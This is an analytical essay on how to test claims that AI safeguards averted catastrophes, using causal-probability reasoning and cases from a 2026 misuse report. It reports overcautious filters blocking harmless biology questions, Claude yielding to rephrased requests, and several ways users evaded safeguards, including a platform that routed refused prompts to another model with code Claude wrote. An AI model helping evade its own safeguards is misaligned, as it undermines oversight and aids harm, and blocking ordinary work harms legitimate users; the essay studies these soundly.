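# Verifying claims that AI safeguards averted a catastrophe

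## What it means to say a safeguard averted a catastrophe

On 10 September 2026, headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) credited Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, with stopping work that might have led to biological weapons. By the next morning, Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* had quoted a user of the social network X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

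An averted-harm claim is a statement that a named safeguard prevented a harm that would otherwise have occurred. AI companies and governments both make such claims about their safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling harm. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers and block the ones they flag), ban accounts, confine systems to closed test environments and hold back releases. An averted-harm claim may be true, inflated or impossible to check. These claims are hard to verify because nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard.

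More has depended on these claims since the middle of 2025, as *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from that year on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes. Until then, the leading developers had argued that their models were safe because they could not give dangerous help with biology. Within three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might be able to, so their safety arguments came to depend on classifiers and on security against model theft. The post found decent evidence for the classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though short of a full safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and the post called xAI's claims dubious.

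### Weaker claims in similar words

A company can move from one claim to a stronger one within a paragraph, so a checker has to establish early which one it is making. The weakest claim is that a safeguard was triggered, such as a classifier flagging a request or a monitor raising an alarm. This can be true even if there was nothing dangerous to catch. In a comment on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a reader recalled Claude stopping mid-sentence over a question about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reader guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter. If so, the filter was triggered by an apparently harmless question.

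A larger claim is that the safeguard stopped an action, meaning that the model gave no answer or the user lost the account. Server logs can settle this, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) consists largely of claims of this kind. In its chapter on conventional weapons, a "disrupted" operation is, by Anthropic's own definition, one where the company banned every account it could link to the actor. The project itself may continue after a ban. A surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service did, because it ran on local machines with local models.

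Claiming that a safeguard lowered a risk means comparing the chance of harm with the safeguard in place to the no-safeguard baseline, which is the estimated probability or amount of harm if the safeguard had been absent and everything else had been the same. A safeguard can lower a risk even if no harm was about to happen.

An averted-harm claim is the strongest kind. It asserts that harm would have occurred in a particular case and that the safeguard prevented it. This requires an identifiable harm, and even that is doubtful in the September biology cases. Anthropic writes of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, admitted the company did not know whether one of the projects, on the chikungunya virus, was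 meant for weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who holds that nobody can determine from these cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme.

Some press coverage added a harm that was missing from Anthropic's account. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* presented blocked requests as thwarted weapons research, and the article under the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not assert. A checker should read the claimant's own wording before judging a claim, since the strongest version in circulation may be someone else's.

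A claim that a safeguard averted a catastrophe has to state the period it covers as well as the harm. Suppose a blocked actor would have finished some dangerous piece of work in March but, having lost access, finishes it in May. The safeguard prevented the harm if the period ends with April, but only delayed it by two months if the period runs to the end of the year. Anthropic reported that the operator was back within days of one takedown in May 2026, a small delay for research that takes months or years. Displacement, which means a blocked actor getting the same help elsewhere, for example from another model, can cut the delay to the few minutes it takes to switch.

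Delaying a catastrophe is still useful. Two months may be long enough for a software company to repair a flaw or for police to make an arrest. The delay has then helped prevent the catastrophe, and whoever used the time deserves part of the credit. A claimant who cannot show that anyone used the time should claim only the delay.

### Only one history happens

Suppose a woman gets a flu jab in October and doesn't catch flu that winter. To know whether the jab protected her, we would have to compare that winter with the same winter without the jab, which never happened. Her staying well isn't enough to show that the jab worked, because most people who skip it also avoid flu in any given year. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a cause on a single case is the difference between two outcomes, and only one of them occurs.

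Each possible case specifies whether the catastrophe happens with the safeguard and whether it would happen without it.

| With the safeguard | Without the safeguard | Effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Harm | Averted the harm |
| No harm | No harm | Made no difference |
| Harm | Harm | Failed |
| Harm | No harm | Caused the harm |

Once the safeguard is in place, we can observe only the left-hand column. If no harm follows, we can rule out that the safeguard failed, as well as the unusual case in which it caused harm. But we can't tell from the outcome whether it averted harm or made no difference.

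Vaccine researchers cannot observe what would have happened to a vaccinated person without the vaccine, so they vaccinate some volunteers at random and compare the two groups. The result is an average, which does not show whether the vaccine protected any particular person. A trial also needs many cases, some of them unprotected, but there is only one world, and a government that expects a disaster will not leave half of it unguarded for comparison. Treating one case must not affect another, either. If a developer blocks its users and they move to a competitor, comparing the two companies will make the displaced misuse look like misuse that the safeguard prevented.

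Parts of the question can be tested by experiment. In a safeguards-off test, a developer disables a model's protective measures and measures what it can do under controlled conditions. The result helps estimate the no-safeguard baseline but doesn't settle it, because a capable model does no harm until somebody uses it for harm. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own evaluations, which provide evidence of capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use that capability to develop a biological weapon.

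A safeguard can greatly lower the risk of a disaster without having averted one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard cuts the yearly probability of a disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent and never causes one itself. If a year then passes without a disaster, the probability that the safeguard averted one is 1.5 per cent (the chance that a disaster would have happened without the safeguard but not with it) divided by 99.5 per cent (the chance of no disaster with the safeguard), which is still about 1.5 per cent. The safeguard cut the risk by three quarters, but the claim that it averted a disaster that year is almost certainly false.

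If p₀ is the probability of harm without the safeguard and p₁ the probability with it, the probability that the safeguard averted harm, given that none occurred, is (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁). This assumes that the safeguard never causes the harm. However good the safeguard is, the result exceeds one half only if p₀ does, so an averted-harm claim is more likely true than not only if the harm would probably have happened without the safeguard. General statistics about rare disasters will hardly ever establish this, but evidence about the particular case might, for example by showing that a capable actor had a working plan and the materials to carry it out.

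### Two ways to misread a quiet period

A quiet period, in which the feared harm does not occur, does not prove that a safeguard worked. A developer might switch on a bioweapons classifier in January, see no AI-assisted attack by December and report a success. But if such attacks are rare, most years would be quiet even without the classifier.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the absence of a catastrophe that the danger was never real. In the preparedness paradox, effective preparation limits the damage, which then makes the danger look small and the preparation wasteful. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits and would have misread the year 2000. Little went wrong on the day, and later accounts have described the effort as an overreaction. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed to how seldom anyone now discusses the ozone hole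 or acid rain, and suggested that neither had been worth worrying about. His claim about ozone is fairly easy to answer, because scientists had measured the damage before governments acted and could keep measuring it afterwards. The same comparison isn't possible for many AI safeguards, because nobody has yet measured the harms they guard against.

The paradox makes preparation budgets easy to cut, because preparation costs money now and its benefit is invisible when it succeeds. A levee can also increase the damage if it fails, because people who live behind it come to think of the land as free of floods and build on it.

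A period without a disaster is, by itself, limited evidence that a safeguard averted one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten years pass without a disaster. If the danger was 10 per cent a year and the safeguard stopped all of it, ten quiet years were certain. If the danger was the same and the safeguard was useless, their probability was 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35 per cent. If there was never any danger, they were again certain. The quiet decade therefore favours a perfect safeguard over a useless one by a factor of nearly three, which is modest evidence, and it cannot distinguish a perfect safeguard from no danger. If the danger was 1 per cent a year, the factor falls to about 1.1, because ten quiet years had a 90 per cent probability even with a useless safeguard. To get further, a checker needs evidence other than the absence of a disaster, such as tests of what the model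 could do or records of people who tried to misuse it.

### Who gains from each mistake

Developers have the most obvious interest in the inflated reading. A story about a foiled plot makes the safeguard look effective and the model look powerful enough to need one. Combs notes accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show off their products. Developers may also have a financial motive. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) mentions that Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn.

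Government agencies are in a similar position. An agency that takes credit for a foiled attack can use it to argue for next year's budget, and can often cite secrecy when asked for evidence. Safety advocates benefit too. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credited Anthropic for catching the attempts. Inglesby then turned to what he called the "more serious bad news", that no US government policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. His point about policy holds whatever the five researchers were doing, but it will sound more urgent to a reader who believes that Anthropic uncovered a weapons programme.

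The dismissive reading suits people who oppose regulation or are burdened by it. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from June 2026, an anonymous biologist accused the company of fear-mongering and warned that its rhetoric would bring government overreach and slow the search for new therapies. The biologist also complained that one Claude model's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. An anonymous post is weak evidence about biological risk, but this one shows who is burdened when safeguards block harmless requests, and why those people might welcome the news that the danger was imaginary.

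A developer that has not paid for strong safeguards also benefits if people conclude that none were needed. Until 2025, the big developers maintained that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers that claim poorly supported by the developers' own test reports.

A source's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, but it can help a checker decide what to ask. Developers, agencies and advocates have reason to leave the no-safeguard baseline vague, so a checker should ask them for it. With people who dismiss the claim, the checker should ask who made attempts, how far they got, and what stopped them.

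### The claimant, the checker and the steps

The procedure for checking an averted-harm claim has two users. The claimant is a company or agency that expects to make such a claim one day and can prepare by writing down its forecast before the outcome, keeping its logs and running safeguards-off tests while the model is still available. The checker is a journalist, regulator, auditor or rival researcher who arrives after the event and has to work with whatever the claimant kept. If the claimant made no forecast or deleted its transcripts, the checker may have to conclude that the claim can no longer be tested.

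To verify a claim that a safeguard averted a catastrophe, investigators break the claim into links that can be checked and find the point where testing has to stop. Before the outcome is known, they file a registered prediction, which is a dated forecast with rules for judging it. Someone independent estimates the no-safeguard baseline. For an incident that somebody stopped, investigators estimate how close it came to catastrophe and, if several safeguards stood in the way, divide the credit among them. They ask reviewers to try to refute the claim and give auditors the raw incident records: the original logs, transcripts, account data and internal messages. They then state what the surviving claim establishes and what it leaves open.

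## Break the claim into links that can be checked

An averted-harm claim may fit into one sentence, but several separate things have to be true before it holds. Suppose, as an invented case, that a classifier blocks a user who wants help making a virus more dangerous. The developer bans the account and says a year later that it averted a pandemic. The claim is true only if all of these links hold:

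1. The user was a real actor who meant to cause harm.
2. The safeguard stopped the help, so the user did not get it from the same model in another session or through another account.
3. There was no displacement to another source of equally good help.
4. With the help, the user would have succeeded at the remaining steps, such as growing the virus and releasing it.
5. No other layer would have stopped the user. A layer is one of several safeguards, run by the same or different bodies, that a harmful act must get past.
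6. The harm would have been catastrophic in scale.

If any link is false, the claim is false, although a weaker claim may still be true. For instance, if only the sixth link is false, the safeguard still averted some harm.

### Multiplying the links

A checker gives each link a probability and multiplies them. The figures here are invented.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Probability, if the links above hold | Running product |
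|---|---|---|---|
| Actor with harmful intent | Publications, funding, employer, purchases, stated aims | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safeguard stopped the help | Server logs, including later sessions and linked accounts | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| No displacement | Tests of rival models, the actor's later activity | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Remaining steps would have succeeded | Materials, equipment, skills, results of earlier trials | 0.4 | 0.054 |
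| No other layer would have stopped them | Records of suppliers, police and regulators | 0.05 | 0.0027 |
| Catastrophic scale | Properties of the agent, past attacks, outbreak models | 0.5 | 0.00135 |

The product is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740.

Each figure has to assume that the links above it hold, because evidence about one link often changes another. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) mentions a user who asked Google's Gemini model for a complete guide to synthesising weaponised biological agents. If the user was serious, the request leaves little doubt about intent. But Anthropic points out that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated actor, because a skilled one would hide it. The request therefore raises the first figure and lowers the fourth, and a checker who based the fourth on an average scientist would overstate the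 product.

Most of the doubt in the invented case comes from the 0.05. If new evidence raised it to 0.5, the product would rise tenfold, to 0.0135 or about 1 in 74. Raising the 0.9 to 1 would only bring the product to 0.0015, or about 1 in 670. A checker should therefore start with the weakest link, even though a developer will usually document the 0.9 most thoroughly because that figure comes from its own logs.

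Starting there can also save work. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a checker with good reason to put one link at 0.05 knows, without checking the others, that the claim is at most 5 per cent likely. The claimant has a much harder job, because six equally strong links must each have a probability of about 0.89 to give a product above one half.

Checkers can also err in the other direction by dividing the chain too finely. Someone might give the remaining steps a probability of 0.4 as a whole, then split them into five stages at 0.7 each and get 0.17, even though the actor and the facts are the same. The later stages should usually get high probabilities, since an actor who has managed the earlier ones has shown some competence. It helps to estimate the link both as a whole and in stages, and to find out why the answers differ.

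A single product also doesn't show how uncertain the figures are. If each figure in the table could be half or twice as large (up to a maximum of 1), the product could be anywhere from about 1 in 47,000 to about 1 in 21. A checker should report that range along with the central figure. Here the whole range is far below one half, so the checker can reject the claim without choosing an exact number.

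The developer was still right to block the user, even though it can't accurately say that it averted a pandemic. If the feared pandemic would have killed a million people, a 1 in 740 chance of averting it saves about 1,350 lives in expectation, which far outweighs the harm of refusing one request.

A developer might make the broader claim that its safeguards must have averted a catastrophe somewhere among all the people they stopped. With about 500 independent cases like the invented one, the chance of at least one averted catastrophe reaches one half. If so, about half of the developers with as many dangerous users but no safeguard should have suffered a catastrophe, and a checker can look for one.

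### The same probability from frequencies

The chain suits a single case with records. Sometimes a checker has only the rates of harm without the safeguard (p₀) and with it (p₁). The probability that one harm-free outcome was an averted catastrophe is then (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁). If p₀ is 1 per cent and p₁ is 0.1 per cent, that probability is 0.9 per cent.

Imagine 1,000 versions of the same year. Without the safeguard, 10 of them end in catastrophe. With it, only 1 does, and since the safeguard never causes a catastrophe, that one must be among the original 10. The safeguard therefore averts a catastrophe in the other 9, which is 0.9 per cent of the 999 guarded years that pass without catastrophe.

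The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that an event would not have occurred without some cause, given that both did occur. Epidemiologists ask whether a patient's illness would have occurred without an earlier exposure, and courts ask the same about an injury and a product. Here the cause is the safeguard and the event is the absence of harm. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that a formula of this kind is exact under two assumptions.

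One assumption, known as monotonicity, is that the safeguard never causes the harm. It could fail if, for example, a biology filter blocked the researchers who would have found a vaccine in time. Without this assumption, Tian and Pearl can only give bounds. The lower bound is the formula above, and the upper bound is p₀ / (1 − p₁), capped at 1. In the example, the upper bound describes a world where the safeguard caused the one catastrophe that happened with it and averted all 10 that would have happened without it, which gives 10 out of 999. The answer therefore lies between 0.90 and 1.00 per cent, so the assumption hardly matters when harm with the safeguard is this rare. The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without adding assumptions or data.

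The other assumption, exogeneity, matters more for AI. It requires that nothing else influence both the presence of the safeguard and the harm. Developers tend to put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so a checker who took p₀ from the record of weaker, less guarded models would probably underestimate it. The formula would then understate the safeguard's contribution. Tian and Pearl supply a correction, but it requires an estimate of how often harm would occur if someone removed the safeguard from the systems that have it.

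The same two rates also imply that the safeguard prevents 90 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Pearl calls this the probability of sufficiency, which here means the probability that the safeguard would have prevented a catastrophe that happened in a year without it. A claimant may quote this much more flattering number instead of the 0.9 per cent.

Courts have often accepted that an exposure probably caused an illness if it at least doubled the risk. The reason, restated in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), is that a relative risk of 2 or more puts the probability of necessity at 50 per cent or more. A safeguard that cuts the yearly risk of harm tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 per cent, fails this test because the event to be explained is the harm-free year, and the safeguard raised its probability only from 99 to 99.9 per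 cent.

Knowing more about a case can greatly change the answer. The 2025 paper also gives bounds that use covariates, which are recorded facts about each case. Suppose the rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent describe all the actors a developer blocks, and that 1 in 100 of these has a laboratory, a plan and the materials. These equipped actors have a 60 per cent probability of causing harm without the safeguard and 6 per cent with it, while the rest are nearly harmless. The probability of an averted catastrophe is still 0.9 per cent for a typical blocked actor, but it is 57 per cent for an equipped one.

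The chain collects that evidence for one actor. The five figures other than 0.9 in the invented example multiply to 0.0015, which is the chain's estimate of p₀ for that user. The 0.9 means the safeguard removed nine tenths of the danger, so p₁ is 0.00015. Putting p₀ and p₁ into the formula gives 0.00135 again.

### Finding evidence for each link

A triggered block is poor evidence of intent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on the model by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives. The company presumably thought most of those blocks had stopped harmless work. A user may also know less about a project's purpose than the institution running it. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic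 or defensive science. A checker therefore needs evidence about the programme as well as the user.

A laboratory accident doesn't require harmful intent, so a claim that a safeguard averted one has to replace the first link with the probability that the dangerous experiments would have gone ahead, and the fourth with the probability of an escape.

Checking the second link requires reading what came after the refusal. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese user linked to a police academy. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Claude also refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who then had more success by splitting the work into small pieces across later sessions. A count of refusals would have made the safeguard look effective in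 both cases.

Evidence about displacement includes what other models would have answered and what the actor could do alone. Both help to measure uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. The actor's own set-up sometimes provides part of this evidence. One China-based researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences was also running a self-hosted model on an internal network, with the software already connected to it.

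Evidence about the remaining steps is mostly physical, such as what the actor owned, whom they employed and whether earlier trials had worked. Safeguards outside the developer's control are harder for it to assess. A developer rarely knows whether a gene-synthesis company would have rejected the order or whether an intelligence service was already watching, so a claimant who has not asked them has no good basis for estimating either probability.

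The sixth and last link is easy to forget because people tend to assume that any biological attack is a catastrophe. The forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts the largest bioterrorist attack in American history, in which followers of the guru Rajneesh in Oregon poisoned 751 people and put 45 in hospital. The attackers had intent, working bacteria and a means of delivery, and nobody stopped them in time, but the harm was small compared with a pandemic. A claimant should say how many deaths or how much damage would count as a catastrophe, because otherwise this link has no definite meaning.

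### Five biological cases

The biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 report is a useful test of the chain because the company published more detail than is usual for such claims.

| Case | Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | The classifier blocked the requests |
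| 2 | Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off the stronger models, and two weaker ones helped for weeks |
| 3 | Grant application on immune-evasion genes in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | The classifier allowed it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| 4 | Atlas of venom peptides, with a pipeline for optimising them | The classifier let most of the work through |
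| 5 | Computational redesign of toxins for a national programme | The classifier let most of the work through |

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases, but banning an account after the work is done is different from refusing the request. The subtitle of Gounder's article credits the company with blocking "five concerning chats". By Anthropic's account, its classifier blocked the requests in one case, pushed a researcher onto weaker models in another, and largely let the other three proceed. The company says this was by design in the two toxin cases, because the classifier is meant to keep known weapons from novices. Anthropic banned those two researchers for using Claude from regions it does not serve.

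In the bird flu case, the second link holds only partly. Anthropic estimates that Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis, study ideas and study design. Help with designing a study sounds like more than clerical work, and the estimate is Anthropic's own. Still, the classifiers probably made the help worse, and Anthropic could support that limited claim by running the same requests through its stronger models with the safeguards off.

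**Intent.** Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that intent remains unknown in all five cases and that Anthropic chose to err on the side of caution. Koblentz told Gounder that to judge intent he would need to know about the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, and the funding, and would need other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. He did not find the choice of pathogens suspicious, because they all circulate naturally and threaten public health. He also did not think the involvement of a military institute settled the matter, because the American military sponsors research on infectious diseases too.

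Commentators disagree about what the researchers' concealment implies. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, argues that people who hide their identity and get around guardrails are hardly conscientious scientists doing basic research. An anonymous biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

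A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Anyone in a blocked country who uses Claude has to hide their location, whether they work on weapons or on vaccines, so the ratio is close to 1 and hiding a location barely changes the probability of the first link. The researcher in the fifth case asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and the viral proteins deliberately vague in quarterly progress reports. That request is stronger evidence because getting around a regional block doesn't require it, although a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results.

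Two outside experts read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, told Volz the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which asserts a link that Anthropic left open. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Volz writes only that they reviewed the report. The published version leaves out the institutions, countries and specific agents, so other readers cannot look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see.

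The only available base rate is rough. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A link to such a state is therefore weak evidence of a weapons project. The company also chose its five published cases as the most notable and novel misuse it had found, so they are not a representative sample.

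**Displacement.** The chikungunya case has the best evidence both that a block worked and that the user had an alternative. The researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the platform automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model. Anthropic adds that the developers wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would reject was sent to Claude instead of the more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

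The research continued after the bans, and Claude helped edit the written results. As Gounder points out, Anthropic did not say which other model received the prompts or whether it answered them. Without that information, a checker cannot put a firm figure on displacement, but a high probability that the researchers had no alternative would be hard to justify.

The working scientists in these five cases may not have needed a model at all. Wain-Hobson quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who saw no example in the report that scientists could not have achieved without AI, though he thought AI put the protocols within reach of more people. Eloit's remark applies best to working scientists like these, and much less to the novices the classifier is meant to stop.

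**Remaining steps and scale.** The bird flu project looks the most serious. Anthropic found signs that the group probably had physical access to virus samples. Related viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people, but a strain that did would be very dangerous, because almost nobody is immune and roughly half of the people with confirmed infections have died. However, the plan was at a very early stage, and the safeguard only reduced the quality of the help. The toxins in the fourth and fifth cases cannot spread from person to person, so a catastrophe would require large amounts and a way to deliver them.

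None of the five cases has good evidence for all six links, and the report contains almost no evidence for other layers. Anthropic does not claim otherwise. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, not as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

### Two bans that did not end the project

Intent is much less of a puzzle in two other cases from the same report, and an averted-harm claim would still fail in both.

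A cell in northern Yemen, which Volz identifies from the context as part of the Houthi militia, used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and was also working on a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. According to Anthropic, its safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why. Anthropic then banned the accounts. It writes in the introduction to its weapons cases that such bans "shut down the whole operation", but it also has evidence that the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that does not rely on Claude.

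The weak link is displacement, although the toolkit does not make the ban useless. A simulator can test guidance software, but it can't write the software or explain a failed launch as a coding assistant can. The ban probably slowed the cell. To estimate by how much, a checker would need to know what the toolkit could do and whether the cell found another model to write code. Without that information, Anthropic can reasonably claim a delay of unknown length.

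In Mali the ban came too late, because the state intelligence service's surveillance platform was already in use. According to Anthropic, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on the system, which monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the software that writes intelligence dossiers on individual phone numbers.

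Displacement hardly matters in this case, because the user had already received the help. The chain breaks at the second link. At most, the ban prevented later improvements to a system that was already watching people. A checker can catch this kind of failure by asking for a timeline of when the actor first got useful help, when the safeguard first intervened, and when the actor had everything the project needed. If the actor had everything before the safeguard first intervened, the safeguard did not prevent the project.

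## Find the point where the claim can no longer be tested

Server logs can show whether a safeguard stopped the help, but later in the chain there is a link where no record, experiment or comparison could tell a true claim from a false one. Claimants often skip that link and offer a period without a catastrophe as proof. As the earlier example showed, ten such years are weak evidence, and the same arithmetic gives how many years would be strong evidence.

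### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose a working safeguard cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, rather than to zero as in the earlier example. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 99.0 per cent (0.999^10) if the safeguard works and 90.4 per cent (0.99^10) if it does nothing. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.09 in favour of the safeguard working. Someone who started the decade 50 per cent confident that the safeguard works should end it 52 per cent confident.

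Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091. An undecided person would need a ratio of 20 to become 95 per cent confident, which would take ln 20 / ln 1.0091 = 2.996/0.00905, or about 331 years. Even a safeguard that works has only a 72 per cent chance of getting through 331 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would be ten times as probable if the safeguard did nothing, so it would cancel the evidence from about 254 years without one.

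The result depends mostly on how dangerous the world was to begin with. In each row below, the safeguard cuts the risk tenfold.

| Yearly risk without the safeguard | Yearly risk with it | Likelihood ratio after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 613 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.6 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.09 | 331 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.01 | 3,327 |

For small risks, the number of years needed is roughly the logarithm of the desired ratio divided by the difference between the two yearly risks. A better safeguard hardly helps, because that difference can't exceed the original risk. If the original risk is 1 per cent, even a perfect safeguard would need 298 years without a catastrophe to reach the desired ratio.

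A checker therefore needs the claimant's figure for the yearly risk to judge what a quiet period shows, and developers have rarely published one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five companies' risk frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none provided for putting probabilities on the risks. If a claimant does name a high figure, people can test the claim fairly soon. If unguarded models had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of five quiet years with such a model in wide use would be only about 3 per cent.

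### The same limit in aircraft software

Doctors use the "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not happened yet. If the event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster with a procedure. At that confidence level, a surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above 1 per cent but not one of 0.5 per cent. The 3 is ln 20 rounded up, because the upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 1 in 20.

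Ten years are too few for the shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26 per cent a year. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with a safeguard that leaves a one in four risk of catastrophe every year. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An AI developer who reports no misuse should have to answer the same questions, since a fraud or a stolen file can go unnoticed for years.

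Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to fly aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program would have to run without failure before someone could believe that it met such a standard.

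They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about its size. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so the program has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For even odds of another billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If the formula is applied to a safeguard, two years without a failure give even odds of two more.

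An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. When a developer draws great confidence from a short quiet period, a checker should ask where the confidence came from, because most of it must have come from something other than the quiet period.

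A good track record with earlier products is weaker evidence about the next one than it may seem. If all n earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe model releases, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh model resembles the others, but developers release new models because those models can do more.

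Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing improved the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, leaving the rare ones. The same probably happens when a developer patches jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The remaining jailbreaks are those that testers seldom find, although a determined attacker may look harder.

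Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test times at NASA in the same period. If a system is allowed a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Testing more copies shortens the wait because each aircraft can fail separately, but there is only one world in which to test whether a safeguard averts a global catastrophe.

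But by their calculations, a system that has to respond only once a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second, needs just 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Many AI safeguards are like this. Real requests for help with a weapon may be rare, but a developer can send a classifier thousands of imitation requests in an afternoon.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. But the results of such tests depend on whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. How much anyone can establish varies with the system, the evidence and the money available.

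### What a clean red-team result can show

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find where it fails. Developers often report that a red team sent a model hundreds of dangerous prompts and got no harmful answer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats each prompt much like a year in the calculation above and asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind.

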